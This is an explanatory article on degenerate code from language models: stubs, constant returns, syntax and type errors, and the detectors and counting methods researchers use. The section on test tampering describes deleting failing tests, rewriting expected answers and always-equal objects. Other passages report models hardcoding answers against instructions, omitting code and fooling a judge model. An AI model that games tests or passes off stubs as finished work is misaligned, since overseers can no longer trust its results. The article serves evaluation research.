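# Trivial programs, placeholder bodies and type errors in code written by language models

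## What counts as a degenerate output in generated code?

*Degenerate output* is code from a language model that does none of the work the task asked for, or that cannot run at all. Examples include a function with nothing inside, a function that returns the same value whatever its input, and code with errors that prevent any of it from running. The term applies regardless of why the model produced the code.

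The term "degenerate output" covers four kinds of fault in generated code. A *trivial program* runs but produces its result without doing the task, such as a function that always returns 0. A *placeholder body* has a comment or a marker where a function's code should be, such as `pass`, `TODO`, `NotImplementedError`, Rust's `unimplemented!()`, or `sorry` in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A *syntax error* breaks the grammar of the language, so the computer cannot read the text as a program. A *type error* applies an operation to a value of the wrong kind, such as dividing a word by a number.

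### From tokens to a program

A language model writes text in tokens, short chunks of characters such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far. A separate procedure picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and appends it to the text, then the process repeats. No step runs the code or checks it against the task. Writing stops when the model emits an end marker, when the text reaches a length limit, or at a string that the experimenter chose in advance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) stopped Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code, at the first new function, class, comment, `if` or `print` at the left margin, because it would otherwise have gone on to write more functions.

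A *sample* is one complete program drawn in this way for one task. A second request usually yields a different sample. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each task.

### The checks, in order

A finished sample goes through up to four checks. First, a parser reads the text according to the language's grammar, and a single missing bracket is enough to stop it. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* distinguishes such syntax errors from exceptions, which occur while a program is running. Second, if the language has a type-checking compiler, the compiler works out what kind of value each expression holds and rejects operations that do not fit. Third, the program runs, and it may crash or never finish. Fourth, tests call the function on known inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. The *verifier* is whatever decides that a program is acceptable. It is usually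 a set of tests, but it can also be a type checker, a proof checker or a second model.

A program that fails one check normally never reaches the next, so the number of failures counted at each check depends on the order of the checks. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) gives figures for 1,260 programs from six models, most of them meant to be playbooks, which are scripts that set up computers. Of these, 42 failed the syntax check, including some responses that were not programs. Another 596 failed to execute, 226 ran but failed the tests, and 334 were correct. These four groups cover 1,198 of the 1,260 programs.

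In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail When Generating Code?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 557 incorrect solutions from six models released in 2022 and 2023. The models were solving tasks from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex. Most of the incorrect solutions compiled and ran, so it took careful tests or a human reader to find the faults.

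Empty or partial code can also make a model's error count misleadingly low. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) studied changes to open-source projects and found one syntax or semantic error from Qwen3-Coder, compared with 40 and 45 from two other models. But Qwen3-Coder had returned empty or partial code for 44 of the changes, which left the analyser less code to check.

### One task, five answers

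Here are five possible samples for the task of returning the second-largest distinct value in a list, or `None` (Python's value for "nothing") if no such value exists.

```python
# Correct solution
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    if len(values) < 2:
        return None
    return values[-2]

# Placeholder body: pass
def second_largest(xs):
    pass

# Trivial program: constant return
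def second_largest(xs):
    return 0

# Placeholder body: stub that raises an error
def second_largest(xs):
    raise NotImplementedError

# Type error
def second_largest(xs):
    return set(xs)[-2]
```

The correct solution turns the list into a set, which drops duplicates, sorts what remains, and takes the second value from the end. All five samples parse. Five tests, two of which expect `None`, give these results:

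| Function body | `[3, 1, 2]`, expects 2 | `[5, 5, 4]`, expects 4 | `[-1, -4, -2]`, expects -2 | `[7, 7]`, expects `None` | `[]`, expects `None` | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2 | 4 | -2 | `None` | `None` | 5 of 5 |
| `pass` | `None` | `None` | `None` | `None` | `None` | 2 of 5 |
| `return 0` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | error | error | error | error | error | 0 of 5 |
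| `return set(xs)[-2]` | `TypeError` | `TypeError` | `TypeError` | `TypeError` | `TypeError` | 0 of 5 |

The two passes for `pass` occur because Python adds an instruction that returns `None` to the end of every function, as snarky.ca's *Unravelling the `pass` statement* shows by listing the low-level instructions. The statement itself does nothing, so `pass` is a placeholder in form but behaves exactly like the trivial program `return None`. A body that holds only a comment would not parse, because Python's grammar requires at least one statement. But if the prompt has already supplied a docstring (a quoted description under the function's name), the docstring counts as that statement, and a comment-only body also returns `None`.

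Programmers legitimately use `NotImplementedError` during development to mark where the real implementation still has to be added, a use described in the Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions*. It is suitable when the user asked for a skeleton, and counts as degenerate only when the task asked for working code. Likewise, `return 0` would be correct if the specification were "always return 0".

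Under the usual scoring, a function containing only `pass` gets no credit for passing two of five tests. Chen and colleagues count a sample as correct only if it passes all the tests for its task, rather than measuring the share it passes. Their main metric, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k samples passes every test. With one sample per task, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval; with 100 samples, it solved 70.2%. One passing sample is enough for a task to count as solved, however bad the others are, so a pass@k score doesn't show how many of the failures were empty functions and how many were nearly correct.

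### Why Rust rejects what Python runs

The earliest check that can catch a fault depends on the language. The table compares Python, without add-on tools, and Rust, a compiled language.

| Fault | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | parser | parser |
| Type error | running, if execution reaches the line | compiler |
| Empty body where the task needs a value | tests | compiler |
| Stub that raises an error | running, if something calls it | running, if something calls it |
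| Trivial program | tests | tests |

The type error in the example comes from indexing a set, whose elements have no positions. Python attaches types to values and checks them when it performs an operation, so it raises `TypeError` only when it reaches the faulty line. Rust's compiler must determine the types of all variables before the program runs, as the Rust Book's *Data Types* explains. Rust allows indexing only on types that implement it, and the Rust documentation's *Error code E0608* describes the compile error for other types, with an example that tries to index an integer. Rust's standard set type does not implement indexing either, so a Rust version of `set(xs)[-2]` would not compile.

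The difference between Python and Rust matters most when the tests don't run the line containing the type error. Suppose the Python sample returned `None` for lists with fewer than two distinct values before reaching `set(xs)[-2]`. It would pass two of the five tests despite the type error. If the tests contained only such lists, it would pass them all, whereas Rust would reject the whole program because of that line. Python programmers can get a similar warning from a separate type checker such as mypy. Type errors also fit the category of degenerate output least neatly, since a Python program may do part of its work before it crashes.

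Compilers are much worse at catching code that does nothing. Rust rejects an empty body in a function declared to return a value, but the `unimplemented!()` macro exists partly to get past that check. The Rust documentation's *Macro unimplemented* explains that it lets code type-check, then always panics (stops abruptly) when execution reaches it. The `todo!()` macro, described in the documentation's *Macro todo*, is also a placeholder that satisfies type analysis. A function that only returns `None` compiles too, and would pass the same two tests as Python's `pass`.

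In *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026), four small models wrote functions from public requirements documents. One model had to write a C++ function that validates a website's HTML. Its explanation covered parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries for the job, but the function body contained only comments and `return true`. The code compiled because `true` has the right type.

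### Wrong algorithms

A sixth answer to the example task, `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, sorts the list and takes the second value from the end, but doesn't remove duplicates or handle short lists. It returns 5 for `[5, 5, 4]` and 7 for `[7, 7]`, and crashes on the empty list. It passes two of the five tests, the same score as `pass`, so the number of passed tests can't distinguish it from an empty function. Still, it is a real attempt at an algorithm, though an incorrect one. It computes a relevant value from the input, and handling duplicates and short lists would fix it.

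Published classifications draw the line between degenerate output and failed attempts in different places. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 faulty Python samples from three older models. Two of their most common categories, misread tasks (about 21%) and missed corner cases (about 15%), consist of wrong algorithms. Their "incomplete generation" category includes missing code, `pass` and empty functions, but also functions that break off in the middle, some of which complete part of the task. The "garbage code" category of Wang and colleagues is broader still. It includes a bare `pass`, a `return []` for a task that needed sorting, reversing and naming digits, and code that makes a real attempt at the wrong goal. Their totals for garbage code therefore overstate the amount of degenerate output.

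Mahmud and colleagues use "stub" for empty, trivial and placeholder function bodies, which is close to the sense of "degenerate" needed here. By that definition, 27.8% of the functions their models wrote under a plain prompt were stubs. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of the field, found no common taxonomy of quality problems in generated code. It uses "degeneration" differently, to mean unnecessary text that disrupts the code.

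The most useful dividing question comes from Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*: does the function compute the value it returns? They gave three inexpensive models 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles with numeric answers, and told them not to write in known answers. Their scheme has six classes:

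- code that attempts the computation and returns its result;
- real computation whose result a fixed value then overrides;
- a bare constant;
- an invented value with a comment admitting that it is a placeholder;
- a sentence where a number belongs;
- an answer that the code never sets.

Functions in the last four categories did not attempt the computation, and they made up 2,913 of the 7,593 functions (38.4%). Wrong algorithms were also common. When a function attempted the computation and returned an answer, the answer was right only 19.3% of the time.

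A trivial program doesn't always return a constant. In that study, one model wrote 792 functions that called a routine that multiplied the problem's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result in a loop. The answers were plausible and different for every problem, but none was correct. A definition limited to constants would miss these functions. A trivial program can also be right. Of 1,843 functions that returned a fixed value, 92 returned the published answer, mostly to early, widely discussed problems. Tests check only the answer, so they can't show whether a program did the work to find it.

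### Test tampering and intent

Deliberate interference with tests is a different behaviour, in which the code deletes a failing test, rewrites the expected answers, or returns an object built to compare as equal to anything. None of the five samples interferes with the tests. The `pass` sample succeeds on two tests because their expected answers happen to be `None`. A lookup table of the five test inputs and their answers would pass every test but still be a trivial program, since it leaves the tests alone and fails on any new list.

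People often call trivial programs and placeholders "shortcuts". Such code does skip the work between input and output, but that does not establish that the model could have produced a working solution or that it aimed to deceive anyone. Tambon and colleagues attribute some incomplete functions to a token limit, which is a setting the model does not choose. The text around the code is also weak evidence of how the model arrived at it. Mahmud and colleagues treat their models' explanations as further output, not as a record of that process, and the same caution applies to a comment stating that a function has calculated its answer.

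## How are these defects detected and counted?

No single check finds all of these defects. A parser catches syntax errors but accepts an empty function. A rule that catches empty functions may also flag short correct solutions. A published rate therefore depends on which detector the researchers used, and also on whether they divided by the number of samples, failures, projects or error messages.

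### Parsers and type checkers

Python's parser, `ast.parse`, can check a program's syntax without tests and without running the program. Researchers first have to extract the program from the model's reply, and how they do this can greatly change the result. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) parsed 53,888 replies from a model whose code was often broken. Using the last marked code block from each reply, 33.10% parsed. Accepting a reply if any of its code blocks parsed gave 33.12%. Passing the whole reply to the parser gave 0.04%, because the markers around a code block are not Python.

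Code that parses can still be empty or wrong. In Fetanat's study, 99.60% of an undamaged model's answers parsed but only 33.74% passed the tests, partly because some tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the prompt.

A type checker catches more, but it checks only that the types of values are compatible, and some languages have loose typing rules. C compilers accept a function that is declared to return a number but has no return statement. Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran (2026) found in *ExeBench-FHD* that about 114,000 functions have a missing return in ExeBench, a collection of 6.56 million C functions. Researchers use ExeBench to train and test decompilers, which reconstruct source code from compiled programs.

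Compilers also reject functions because of faults outside them. The small models that Mahmud and colleagues tested often wrote C++ functions that used undefined types, such as `Voucher`. The models wrote up to five functions for each passage, or section, of a requirements document. For one model, an undeclared type or name was the first error in 68% to 70% of the sections whose code failed to compile. Counting every compilation failure as a type error would mix missing definitions with operations on the wrong kind of value.

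### Rules for spotting stubs

Most stubs parse and many compile, so finding them takes a rule about the function body. The simplest rule is based on line count. Ashok and colleagues call a body trivial if it is empty, is a single return statement, or has at most two lines, not counting blank lines and comments. Their rule flags 1,827,693 of 6,564,549 functions, or 27.8%. Of those flagged, 1,803,896 have at most two lines, and the other 23,797 have a single return statement that runs over more than two lines.

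These functions are not failed answers from a model. They come from real projects on GitHub, and Ashok and colleagues flag them because they are easy to decompile and so raise average scores. Short functions are often correct. One HumanEval task asks whether a number is the sum of four positive even numbers, and the reference solution is `return n >= 8 and n % 2 == 0`. The model StarCoder answered the same task with `pass`, as Wang and colleagues recorded. The two-line rule flags both. It would also flag this correct solution to the second-largest task:

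```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2] if len(set(xs)) > 1 else None
```

If more than a quarter of functions in real projects are this short, a similar share in a model's output is weak evidence of defects.

There is no clearly better cutoff in the data either. As Ashok and colleagues raise the line limit, the share of flagged functions climbs steadily, with no sudden jump that would separate trivial functions from the rest. In one of ExeBench's test sets, a two-line limit flags 27.4% of functions and a ten-line limit flags 75.2%. If the ten-line rule also requires that the body contain no branches or loops, it flags 46.6%.

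A line count would miss worthless bodies that are long. Wang and colleagues found 36 answers longer than 100 words, of which only four were correct. In 22 of the 32 wrong answers, the model had repeated nearly the same lines. SantaCoder, asked for the depth of nested brackets in a string, kept deleting brackets from the string.

Other rules look at what the statements do. Mahmud and colleagues wrote a program that sorts each function into one of five classes:

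- empty bodies;
- bodies that only print something, return a constant or declare variables;
- placeholders, recognised by wording such as "TODO", "simulate" or "in a real implementation";
- minimal bodies, with a few statements and no branches or loops;
- bodies with recognisable logic.

Empty, trivial and placeholder bodies count as stubs. To test the program, two annotators independently labelled 100 functions, 20 from each class, without seeing the program's labels. The program had flagged 60 of the functions as stubs. The first annotator judged 39 of those to be stubs, and the second judged 49. Among the 40 functions it had not flagged, the first annotator found four stubs and the second found eight. The program therefore flags too many functions as stubs, at least on this sample.

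Scaling down the 27.8% stub rate by the same proportion would be wrong because the sample had equal numbers from each class. In the full data, about two thirds of the stubs were empty bodies, which are probably the easiest to classify correctly.

Researchers also disagree about how to count functions that return a constant. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed function bodies from existing projects and had coding agents write them again. A second model then compared each new version with the original and gave it one of ten labels. The "incomplete" label covers empty bodies, markers such as `NotImplementedError` and `todo!()`, and return statements with a comment that leaves the work for later. A constant return without such a comment is not automatically labeled incomplete, because it may be the intended implementation.

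Mahmud and colleagues' definition of a stub includes `return 0`, but Patel and colleagues' definition includes it only if a comment or other wording marks it as a stub. The broader definition wrongly flags functions that are supposed to return a constant, while the narrower one misses trivial programs that aren't marked as unfinished. Two studies may therefore report different stub rates only because they define stubs differently.

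### Checks on the output

Running a program can expose a stub that its text doesn't reveal, but only if the check asks the right thing of the output. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, wanted to know how many different working programs a model could write for the same prompt. They used 108 open-ended tasks that described the input but required no particular answer. For a program g and test inputs t₁ to t_L, they defined a validity function:

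- V(g) = 1 if g runs without error and returns a non-null output on every test input;
- V(g) = 0 otherwise.

A constant function satisfies this definition. If g is `return 0`, it runs without error on every input and returns 0, which is not null, so V(g) = 1. A function whose body is `pass` returns `None`, which is null, so V(g) = 0.

Shypula and colleagues then compare programs by their list of outputs, S(g) = (g(t₁), …, g(t_L)), and count programs with the same list as one program. One of their diversity scores is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of samples. A hundred copies of `return 0` all have the list (0, …, 0), so they count as one program and score 1/100. But the hundred programs from `return 0` to `return 99` all have different lists, so they get the maximum score of 1.

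That is not a fault in the original study, since its tasks had no right answer and it used the function to screen out broken code. The same rule is a problem when used to judge whether a program has done a specific task. On the task of finding the second-largest number in a list, it would reject the correct solution, which returns `None` for `[7, 7]`, and accept `return 0`.

An extra check is to flag any program whose outputs are all the same. This catches `return 0`, but it only works if the test inputs have different correct answers. If the only tests were `[7, 7]` and `[]`, the check would also flag the correct solution, which returns the same value for both. The check also misses meaningless output that varies, such as `return len(xs) * 97 + 13`, a simpler version of the arithmetic that Adikari and Herath found. Tests of GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, also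 have to account for kernels that produce plausible output without doing the required computation.

The table applies four of these checks to versions of `second_largest`, using the five test inputs from the earlier example. All seven versions parse.

| Function body | At most two lines | Stub marker | Error or null output | Same output every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four lines | – | – | flagged | – |
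| Correct, one line | flagged | – | flagged | – |
| `pass` | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| `return 0` | flagged | – | – | flagged |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | flagged | flagged | flagged | no output |
| `return set(xs)[-2]` | flagged | – | flagged | no output |
| `return len(xs) * 97 + 13` | flagged | – | – | – |

Only the line count flags the last function, and it would miss the function if the arithmetic were spread over three lines. Catching it requires a test with a known answer or someone who reads the code.

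### Sorting failures by hand

Human readers can recognise a useless function whatever its form, but they have to agree on the categories first, and the work is slow. In Wang and colleagues' study, four authors labelled the causes of errors. Their agreement score was 0.37 at first, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, added missing categories and labelled new batches, their final score was 0.91. Labelling the 557 wrong answers took about 328 person-hours, or roughly 35 minutes per answer.

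Two of the study's 13 categories come close to describing stubs: "meaningless code snippet" and "only comments". The study's companion website, Purdue University's *LLM Code Error*, ranks the categories for each model. Meaningless snippets were StarCoder's most common error but don't appear in the lists for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which do include comment-only answers. Those two lists are based on few wrong answers, 42 from GPT-3.5 and 18 from GPT-4, compared with 144 from InCoder, the weakest model.

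A study of newer models has no category for stubs. Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 tasks from four benchmarks. All six models failed 114 of the tasks, and the authors inspected those failures. They found four patterns, and a task could show more than one:

| Pattern | Times found |
|---|---|
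| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 67 |
| Task mistaken for a different kind of problem | 45 |
| Wrong output format | 42 |
| Mishandled edge case | 29 |

All four are faults in real attempts to solve the task. For example, in one HumanEval task about nested brackets, every model treated the question as the familiar problem of checking whether brackets balance.

Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues' results fit the pattern in Wang and colleagues' data, where meaningless snippets were common among smaller models and absent for the two largest. But these results don't show that stubs had disappeared by 2025, because the study did not measure a stub rate. Each model gave one answer per task, and 1,344 of those answers failed. The four patterns cover only the 684 failures on the 114 tasks that every model failed. The other 660 were on tasks that at least one model solved, so if a model returned `pass`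 on one of them, that stub would not show up in the results.

Even within the 114 tasks, the researchers looked for patterns that recurred across six answers, so an occasional stub might not have been given a category. Stubs were still common in 2026 in the studies by Mahmud and colleagues and by Adikari and Herath. The safest reading is that when strong models from 2025 all failed a short, well-tested task, the recurring faults were wrong algorithms and missed details.

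### Judge models

A *judge model* is a language model used to assess whether an answer is acceptable. It needs no tests and can review far more code than a person can. Patel and colleagues used one, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to label 2,517 records. A person then checked 50 of the labels on whether the agent had changed how the function validates its inputs or handles errors, and confirmed 48 of them (96%). This check did not measure how well the judge finds stubs, which would need a separate audit.

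Fetanat's study shows how badly a judge model's score can hide broken code. It used three versions of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained further with rewards based on test results, and one trained further with rewards based on a judge model's verdicts. An earlier run had saved 32 answers from each version for each of 421 Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP, another set of short tasks. Fetanat then downloaded the released models and drew 128 new answers per problem from each on different hardware, or 53,888 per model. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each answer using the problem and a reference solution.

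| | Original | Trained on tests | Trained on a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid code, first run | 0.39% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| Invalid code, second run | 0.40% | 63.04% | 66.90% |
| Judge's pass@32, first run | 95.96% | 95.72% | 96.67% |
| Judge's pass@32, second run | 96.10% | 92.70% | 93.95% |

"Invalid" here means the code was empty or did not parse. For both trained models, invalid code rose from less than 1% of answers to well over half, while the judge's score fell by about three percentage points.

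The model trained on a judge produced 36,051 invalid answers, and 98.6% of them had one of two bracket errors. In 29,924 answers, a closing bracket had no opening bracket, and in 5,638, a closing bracket was of the wrong type. A typical line was `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, which has one closing bracket too many. The original model's 216 invalid answers were much more varied, and only 26 of them had either error. A length limit doesn't explain the errors, because cutting a program short tends to leave brackets open, and only one of the 36,051 answers had that problem.

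The judge's score stayed high for two reasons. The judge approved 60.56% of the invalid answers from the model trained on a judge, compared with 83.35% of the valid ones, and pass@32 requires only one approval in 32 attempts. If each answer had an independent 60% chance of approval, the judge would reject all 32 with probability 0.4³², which is less than one in a trillion. Answers to the same problem aren't independent, so the actual score is lower than this suggests. With one attempt per problem, the judge scored the original model 16 points higher than the one trained on a judge, but the gap was only 0.7 points with 128 attempts.

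To fix this, Fetanat counts an approval only if the code also parses. This cut the damaged model's pass@128 from 96.44% to 66.51% and left the original model's at 97.15%. Running the tests gave much lower scores, 28.27% for the damaged model and 44.18% for the original. These test scores understate what the models could do, because the MBPP prompts left out function names that the tests needed, but the parsing results are unaffected. When Fetanat supplied the names and drew new answers, the original model's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

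A controlled experiment supports the main finding. Fetanat added one extra bracket to answers from the original model and had the judge score them again. When about 60% of the answers had the extra bracket, pass@32 fell from 96.20% to 95.96%. When 99.5% had it, none of the programs could run, but the judge still scored them at 91.92%.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The two damaged models came through the same release process, so they count as one incident, and its cause is unknown because records are missing. The study doesn't establish that the extra training broke the models. A different judge might also detect more invalid answers. A smaller judge from the same family approved only 30.4% of those from the model trained on a judge, and that model's pass@32 under the smaller judge fell by about 16 points between the runs. Still, checking whether code parses is so easy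 that there is little reason to publish a judge's score without it.

### Choosing what to divide by

Even with a perfect detector, the stub rate depends on whether stubs are counted as a share of all samples or only of failures. Suppose that a model writes 100 samples, of which 40 fail, and that 8 of the failures are stubs. A better model writes 100 samples, of which 10 fail, and 4 of those are stubs. The better model has a lower stub rate among all samples (4% against 8%) but a higher one among failures (40% against 20%).

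| | Failures | Stubs | Stubs as a share of samples | Stubs as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 8 | 8% | 20% |
| Better model | 10 | 4 | 4% | 40% |

The better model writes half as many stubs, but stubs make up twice as large a share of its failures because its failure rate is only a quarter of the other model's. As long as every stub fails, the share of failures equals the stub rate divided by the failure rate. The share of samples measures how often a user will receive a stub, while the share of failures is more useful to a developer deciding which fault to work on next.

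Studies that collect only wrong answers can measure a defect's share of failures, but not its share of all answers. Wang and colleagues report that 64.0% of the failures on tasks with prompts longer than 150 words fell into their broad "garbage code" category, which doesn't mean that 64.0% of all answers to those prompts did. The two shares differ most for strong models, which fail less often. A single comment-only answer from GPT-4 would be 5.6% of its 18 failures but only 0.6% of the 164 tasks.

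Tambon and colleagues allowed a faulty program to have several labels, so a share of labels differs from a share of programs. "Incomplete generation" accounts for 9.57% of the roughly 490 labels on their 333 programs, which is about 47 programs, or 14% of the sample.

Filtering the data before counting also changes the result. In ExeBench, 27.8% of all functions are trivial by the two-line rule. Among the third of functions that Ashok and colleagues could compile, link and convert back to assembly code, 39.7% are. Short functions with few dependencies are the most likely to build, so a study limited to code that builds will find a higher proportion of them.

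Rates per project are higher than rates per function because a single defective function makes the whole project count as defective. If each function has an independent 2% chance of being a stub, a project of 20 functions has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one. This matters when reading results such as those from CRUST-Bench, a set of C projects for translation into Rust, which are reported per project. Mahmud and colleagues' data shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. For three of their models under a plain prompt, 16.5% of the sections compiled on the first attempt, but only 8.4% compiled with every planned function present and filled in, so about half of the sections that compiled had at least one stub or missing function.

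Error messages are the least reliable unit for counting defects. If ten functions use an undefined type, the compiler may report ten or more errors for one omission. That program then counts as more defective than a program with one error message, even if both take a single line to fix. A stub that compiles produces no error message, so it isn't counted.

### Errors that hide other errors

Counting only the first error in each program avoids that inflation, but it hides whatever comes after. Python's parser normally stops at the first syntax error. One of Fetanat's examples is this line:

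```python
print(has_close_elements([1.0, 2.0, 3.0]], 0.5)))
```

The line has an extra square bracket and an extra round bracket. The parser reports the square bracket and stops, so the line counts as one error of one type. If the program also added a number to a string further down, nobody would find that error until someone had fixed the brackets.

An error found by one check can also hide an error that a later check would find. Suppose that 30 of 100 programs have a syntax error, 20 have a type error, and the two occur independently, so about 6 programs have both. If syntax is checked first, a count of only the first error in each program gives 30 syntax errors and about 14 type errors. If a new method removed every syntax error and changed nothing else, the count of type errors would rise to 20, and the model would appear to have got worse at types.

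The same masking affects other analysis tools. Mahmud and colleagues ran cppcheck, a program that looks for faults in C++ code, on 653 files written under the plain prompt. It could not parse 236 of them, so the lack of warnings for those files does not show that they were free of faults.

Dividing the failures at each check by the number of programs that reached it partly corrects this bias. In the example, 70 programs reach the type checker and 14 of them fail, which gives the true rate of 20%. This works only because the example assumes that the faults are independent. If programs with syntax errors are also more likely to have type errors, the programs that reach the type checker have fewer type errors than average, and even the corrected rate is too low.

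## Why do models leave placeholder bodies, and how often?

Placeholder bodies have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. For example, raising the token limit won't help a model that can't do the task. The table lists five causes, the signs each tends to leave in the code, and a change that would help confirm each one.

| Cause | Typical result | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
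| Token limit | The code breaks off, often in the middle of a statement | Raise the limit |
| Long input | Most of the code is there, but comments stand in for some blocks | Give the model one function at a time |
| Edit format | "Rest of method here" replaces code that already existed | Ask for edits in another format |
| Stub in the starting code | The original marker is still in place | Supply the function's signature without the marker |
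| Task too hard or too vague | The hard part is missing, even from a short program | Use a stronger model, or add the missing information |

### Output that stops too early

A token limit cuts off a reply at a fixed length, even if the program is incomplete. The cutoff usually leaves an obvious sign, such as an unclosed bracket. But a Python reply that ends just after a function's docstring still parses, and it looks exactly like a stub in a finished reply.

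The text after a gap helps show whether the output limit caused it. If a comment such as `# handle remaining cases` is followed by three complete functions, the limit didn't cause the gap, because the model kept writing. Most model services also report whether a reply reached the limit, so researchers can count those cases separately.

A code model can also write endless comments instead of a solution, as *When to Stop?* (2024) describes. Outputs often ran too long in general, with 59% to 100% containing unneeded text, depending on the model and language.

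Models that reason before they answer run a similar risk. Mahmud and colleagues allowed one of their small models, DeepCoder, 8,192 tokens per reply, compared with 1,536 for the other three, because it writes out long reasoning first. The prompt asked for three to six steps of explanation per function, but DeepCoder sometimes got stuck in a loop and wrote as many as 424. Such a loop can use up all the tokens before the code begins.

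### Long inputs

The clearest evidence on length comes from *LLMigrate* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies "laziness" in OpenAI's GPT-4o when it translates C code into Rust. The paper counts a translation as lazy if the model replaces or skips any substantial block of code, sometimes leaving a brief comment in its place. This definition covers only what is missing from the code, not why.

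GPT-4o left code out of 1.67% of translations of fewer than 200 lines. At about 700 lines, the rate was 47.4%.

A longer file has more blocks that could be missing, and one missing block is enough to count, but this explains only part of the increase. If the short pieces averaged 100 lines and every 100 lines carried an independent 1.67% risk, a 700-line file would have a risk of 1 − 0.9833⁷, or about 11%. The actual rate was more than four times as high, so a given block was more likely to be missing from a long file than from a short one. The exact figures deserve some caution because they match fractions as small as 1 in 60 and 9 in 19 and may rest on few translations.

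Liu and colleagues responded by translating one function at a time, since single functions are usually short. Their tool works as follows:

1. It splits the C code into functions and records which functions call which.
2. For each function, it gives GPT-4o the declarations of everything the function uses, but not the full code behind them, which keeps the prompt short.
3. It compiles the translation and, if that fails, sends the errors back to the model up to three times.
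4. If the function still doesn't compile, it uses C2Rust, a rule-based translator whose output is accurate but mostly lacks Rust's memory-safety guarantees.
5. It joins the functions into one Rust module.

On three parts of the Linux kernel, people then had to change less than 15% of the lines on average. That result depends on the repairs and the fallback as well as the splitting, so the low omission rate for short inputs is better evidence that splitting itself helps.

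Liu and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o may omit code to get past Rust's strict compiler. The effect of length neither confirms nor rules this out, and models also omit code when no compiler is involved. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) reports that models given a larger piece of code often left parts of it out of their output. These models were only asked to write comments, so the difficulty of writing new code can't explain the omissions.

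### Edit formats and "rest of method here"

A programmer explaining a change to a colleague often shows only the new lines and adds "the rest stays the same", and the colleague knows to keep the existing code. When a model writes the same thing as a comment and an editing tool pastes the reply into a file, the comment replaces the code it refers to.

Aider, an open-source coding assistant, had this problem with the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark that Aider's developer built to provoke it. In an earlier set of 133 small exercises, the model had left comments in place of code on only two or three tasks, so the developer made 89 new tasks from long methods inside larger classes in nine popular Python projects. In each one, the model had to move a method out of its class and make it a separate function.

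The model only has to copy a long piece of code accurately into a new function. The test checks that the file parses, that the new function exists and has about as many syntax elements as the old method, and that the class has shrunk by about that amount. A function with a comment for a body fails the size check.

The developer compared two edit formats. In the first, the model writes a block of existing text and its replacement. The second is the unified diff, a common format that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign.

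| Edit format | GPT-4 Turbo's score | Tasks with lazy comments | Score of GPT-4 from June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and replace | 20% | 12 of 89 | 26% |
| Unified diff | 61% | 4 of 89 | 59% |

Aider's explanation is that programs usually read diffs, so a model writing one is less likely to leave informal notes for a person. This is plausible, but the score rose by about 36 tasks, and only 12 tasks had lazy comments to begin with. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as edits that the tool could apply correctly.

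The older GPT-4 could handle only about 8,000 tokens at once, and 28% of the tasks were longer than that, so it could not have scored above 72% in either format. Aider also tried popular tricks, such as telling the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000, but these lowered the score in both formats.

These scores describe models from 2023 and are no guide to current ones, though GPT-4o was still leaving out code in 2025. The way models edit files has changed more than this habit. Many agents now open files, change them and run the tests, so a method replaced by a comment often causes a test failure while the agent can still fix it.

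### Stubs in the starting code and in training data

Some benchmarks give the model a file of function signatures to fill in, each with a placeholder body such as `NotImplementedError` or `unimplemented!()`. If the model misses one, the final program contains a stub that the model didn't write. Leftover placeholders in these benchmarks, including CRUST-Bench, therefore measure unfinished work rather than a tendency to write placeholders.

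Training data also contains many stubs, because programmers often leave them as reminders, as *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) describes. A model trained to predict public code will learn that pattern. *When to Stop?* gives a similar explanation for unneeded output, which is that models produce extra functions, tests and comments because training files contain many of them in a row.

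This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would be to train two models on the same code, with the stubs removed for one of them, and compare how many stubs each writes.

### Hard or vague tasks

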